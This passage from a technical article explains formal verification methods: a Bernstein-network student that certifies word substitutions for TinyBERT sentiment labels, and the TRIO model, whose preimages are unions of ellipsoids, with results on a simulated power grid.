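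A transformer's usual operations are not Bernstein activations, so the first three blocks were kept and a Bernstein network, the student, was trained to imitate the last block and the classifier. The student was 88.5% accurate, compared with 88.7% for TinyBERT, and the two gave the same label for 99.2% of the test sentences.

The student still multiplies some of its internal values together, which a layered Bernstein network can't do directly. Albool and Shoukry rewrote each product as a difference of squares,

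ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4,

since a Bernstein activation can represent a square exactly. The rewritten network has 1,395 neurons.

The sentiment experiment used 43 sentences that both models classified correctly and let one important word vary in each. The first three blocks turn this word into 312 numbers, which are the inputs for the backward analysis. The input box let each number move by up to one standard deviation, and the target was the sentence's correct label.

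To find out which real words each sentence's box contained, Albool and Shoukry tried 21,619 candidates in each of the 43 sentences and ran the first three blocks on the results. In total, 6,321 substitutions fell inside the boxes. BernBRS proved that 6,320 of them keep the label in the student and left one undecided. Albool and Shoukry then ran TinyBERT on all 6,321 changed sentences, and every one kept its label.

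In the positive sentence "jones does offer a brutal form of charisma", the certified substitutes for "brutal" include "ruthless", which is usually a negative word. The certificate therefore applies to the word only as used in this sentence.

BernBRS certified only the student. TinyBERT agreed with the student on these 6,321 substitutions, but the two models could disagree on another word or sentence. The test was also fairly easy, because the boxes contained less than 1% of the candidate substitutions, and those in the published examples are mostly close in meaning to the original word, such as "focus" for "focused". Since no substitution changed the label, the test doesn't show how well the method separates words that change the label from words that don't.

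### A function with exact preimages

A certificate for a substitute model applies to the original only if the difference between them has a known limit. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, state this condition for TRIO, a type of model whose preimages are available as explicit shapes. TRIO gives up the usual layered structure and computes

F(x) = the smallest of βᵣ + φᵣ(dᵣ(x)), for r = 1 to Q.

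Each of the Q components has a center cᵣ and measures the distance dᵣ(x) from it, with

dᵣ(x)² = (x − cᵣ)ᵀAᵣ(x − cᵣ).

The matrix Aᵣ lets distance count more in some directions than in others. The function φᵣ starts at zero and always increases. It can be a power function or a neural network, and training adjusts it together with the centers, the matrices and the offsets βᵣ.

F(x) is the smallest of its components, so F(x) ≤ g exactly when at least one component is at most g. Since φᵣ is increasing, component r is at most g when dᵣ(x) ≤ φᵣ⁻¹(g − βᵣ). The inputs that satisfy this form an ellipsoid around cᵣ, but no inputs satisfy it if βᵣ is greater than g. The preimage is therefore the union of at most Q ellipsoids. Finding each ellipsoid's radius takes only a one-dimensional search, even if φᵣ is a large neural network.

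For example, let F(x) be the smaller of (x + 2)² and 1 + |x − 3|. For g = 2.25, the first component gives [−3.5, −0.5] and the second gives [1.75, 4.25]. The preimage is exactly their union. For g = 0.25, only the first component contributes, and the preimage is [−2.5, −1.5].

This form also gives a formula for the problem that INVPROP solves approximately, finding the lowest value of a·x over the preimage. If the domain has no limits, the lowest value over an ellipsoid with radius R is

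a·c − R√(aᵀA⁻¹a),

and the smallest of these values is the answer for the whole preimage.

The preimage is exact for the learned function F, but F only approximates the true function f. If the two never differ by more than ε, the inputs with F(x) ≤ g + ε form an outer set for f(x) ≤ g, and those with F(x) ≤ g − ε form an inner set. The bound ε must hold everywhere in the domain, so an average error on test data isn't enough. Hess and Feuerriegel don't compute a guaranteed bound in their experiments.

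They prove that TRIO can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain as closely as desired, but this may take many components. If f changes by at most K per unit of distance and every input is within h of a center, some choice of the other parameters keeps the error to at most Kh. Halving h takes about 2^d times as many centers for d inputs, which is 32 times as many for five inputs and 131,072 for HalfCheetah's 17. Learned shapes may do better than this general guarantee.

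In a test with two inputs and a known function, TRIO used 64 components and computed a preimage in 0.01 seconds after training. The overlap with the true preimage, measured as their shared area divided by the area of their union, was 0.96. PREMAP2, applied to a ReLU network with about the same number of parameters, reached an overlap of 0.80 after 228 seconds. But PREMAP2 computed an inner set for an ordinary trained network, while TRIO first had to learn the function in a special form. On a family of functions with increasing numbers of separate regions, TRIO's overlap fell from 0.99 to 0.84 because F matched f less closely.

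The most practical test used a simulated electricity network. The five inputs were the power levels of renewable generators, each between 0 and 25 megawatts, and the models learned to predict how close the grid was to its safety limits. The task was to maximize total generation without exceeding those limits. TRIO found the best solution for its learned model in 7 milliseconds. Over ten training runs, its solutions averaged 109.5 megawatts, and all passed a check in the full simulator. An exact solver for a ReLU network took 11.5 seconds and found solutions averaging 113.5 megawatts, but several exceeded the grid's limits. A local search on a smooth neural network averaged 112 megawatts in 0.22 seconds, and its solutions also passed, although it couldn't prove that they were the best for its model. Hess and Feuerriegel had set each model's safety threshold to accept at most 0.1% of the unsafe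 examples in a validation set, so the evidence that TRIO's solutions were safe came from sampled data and the final simulator check.
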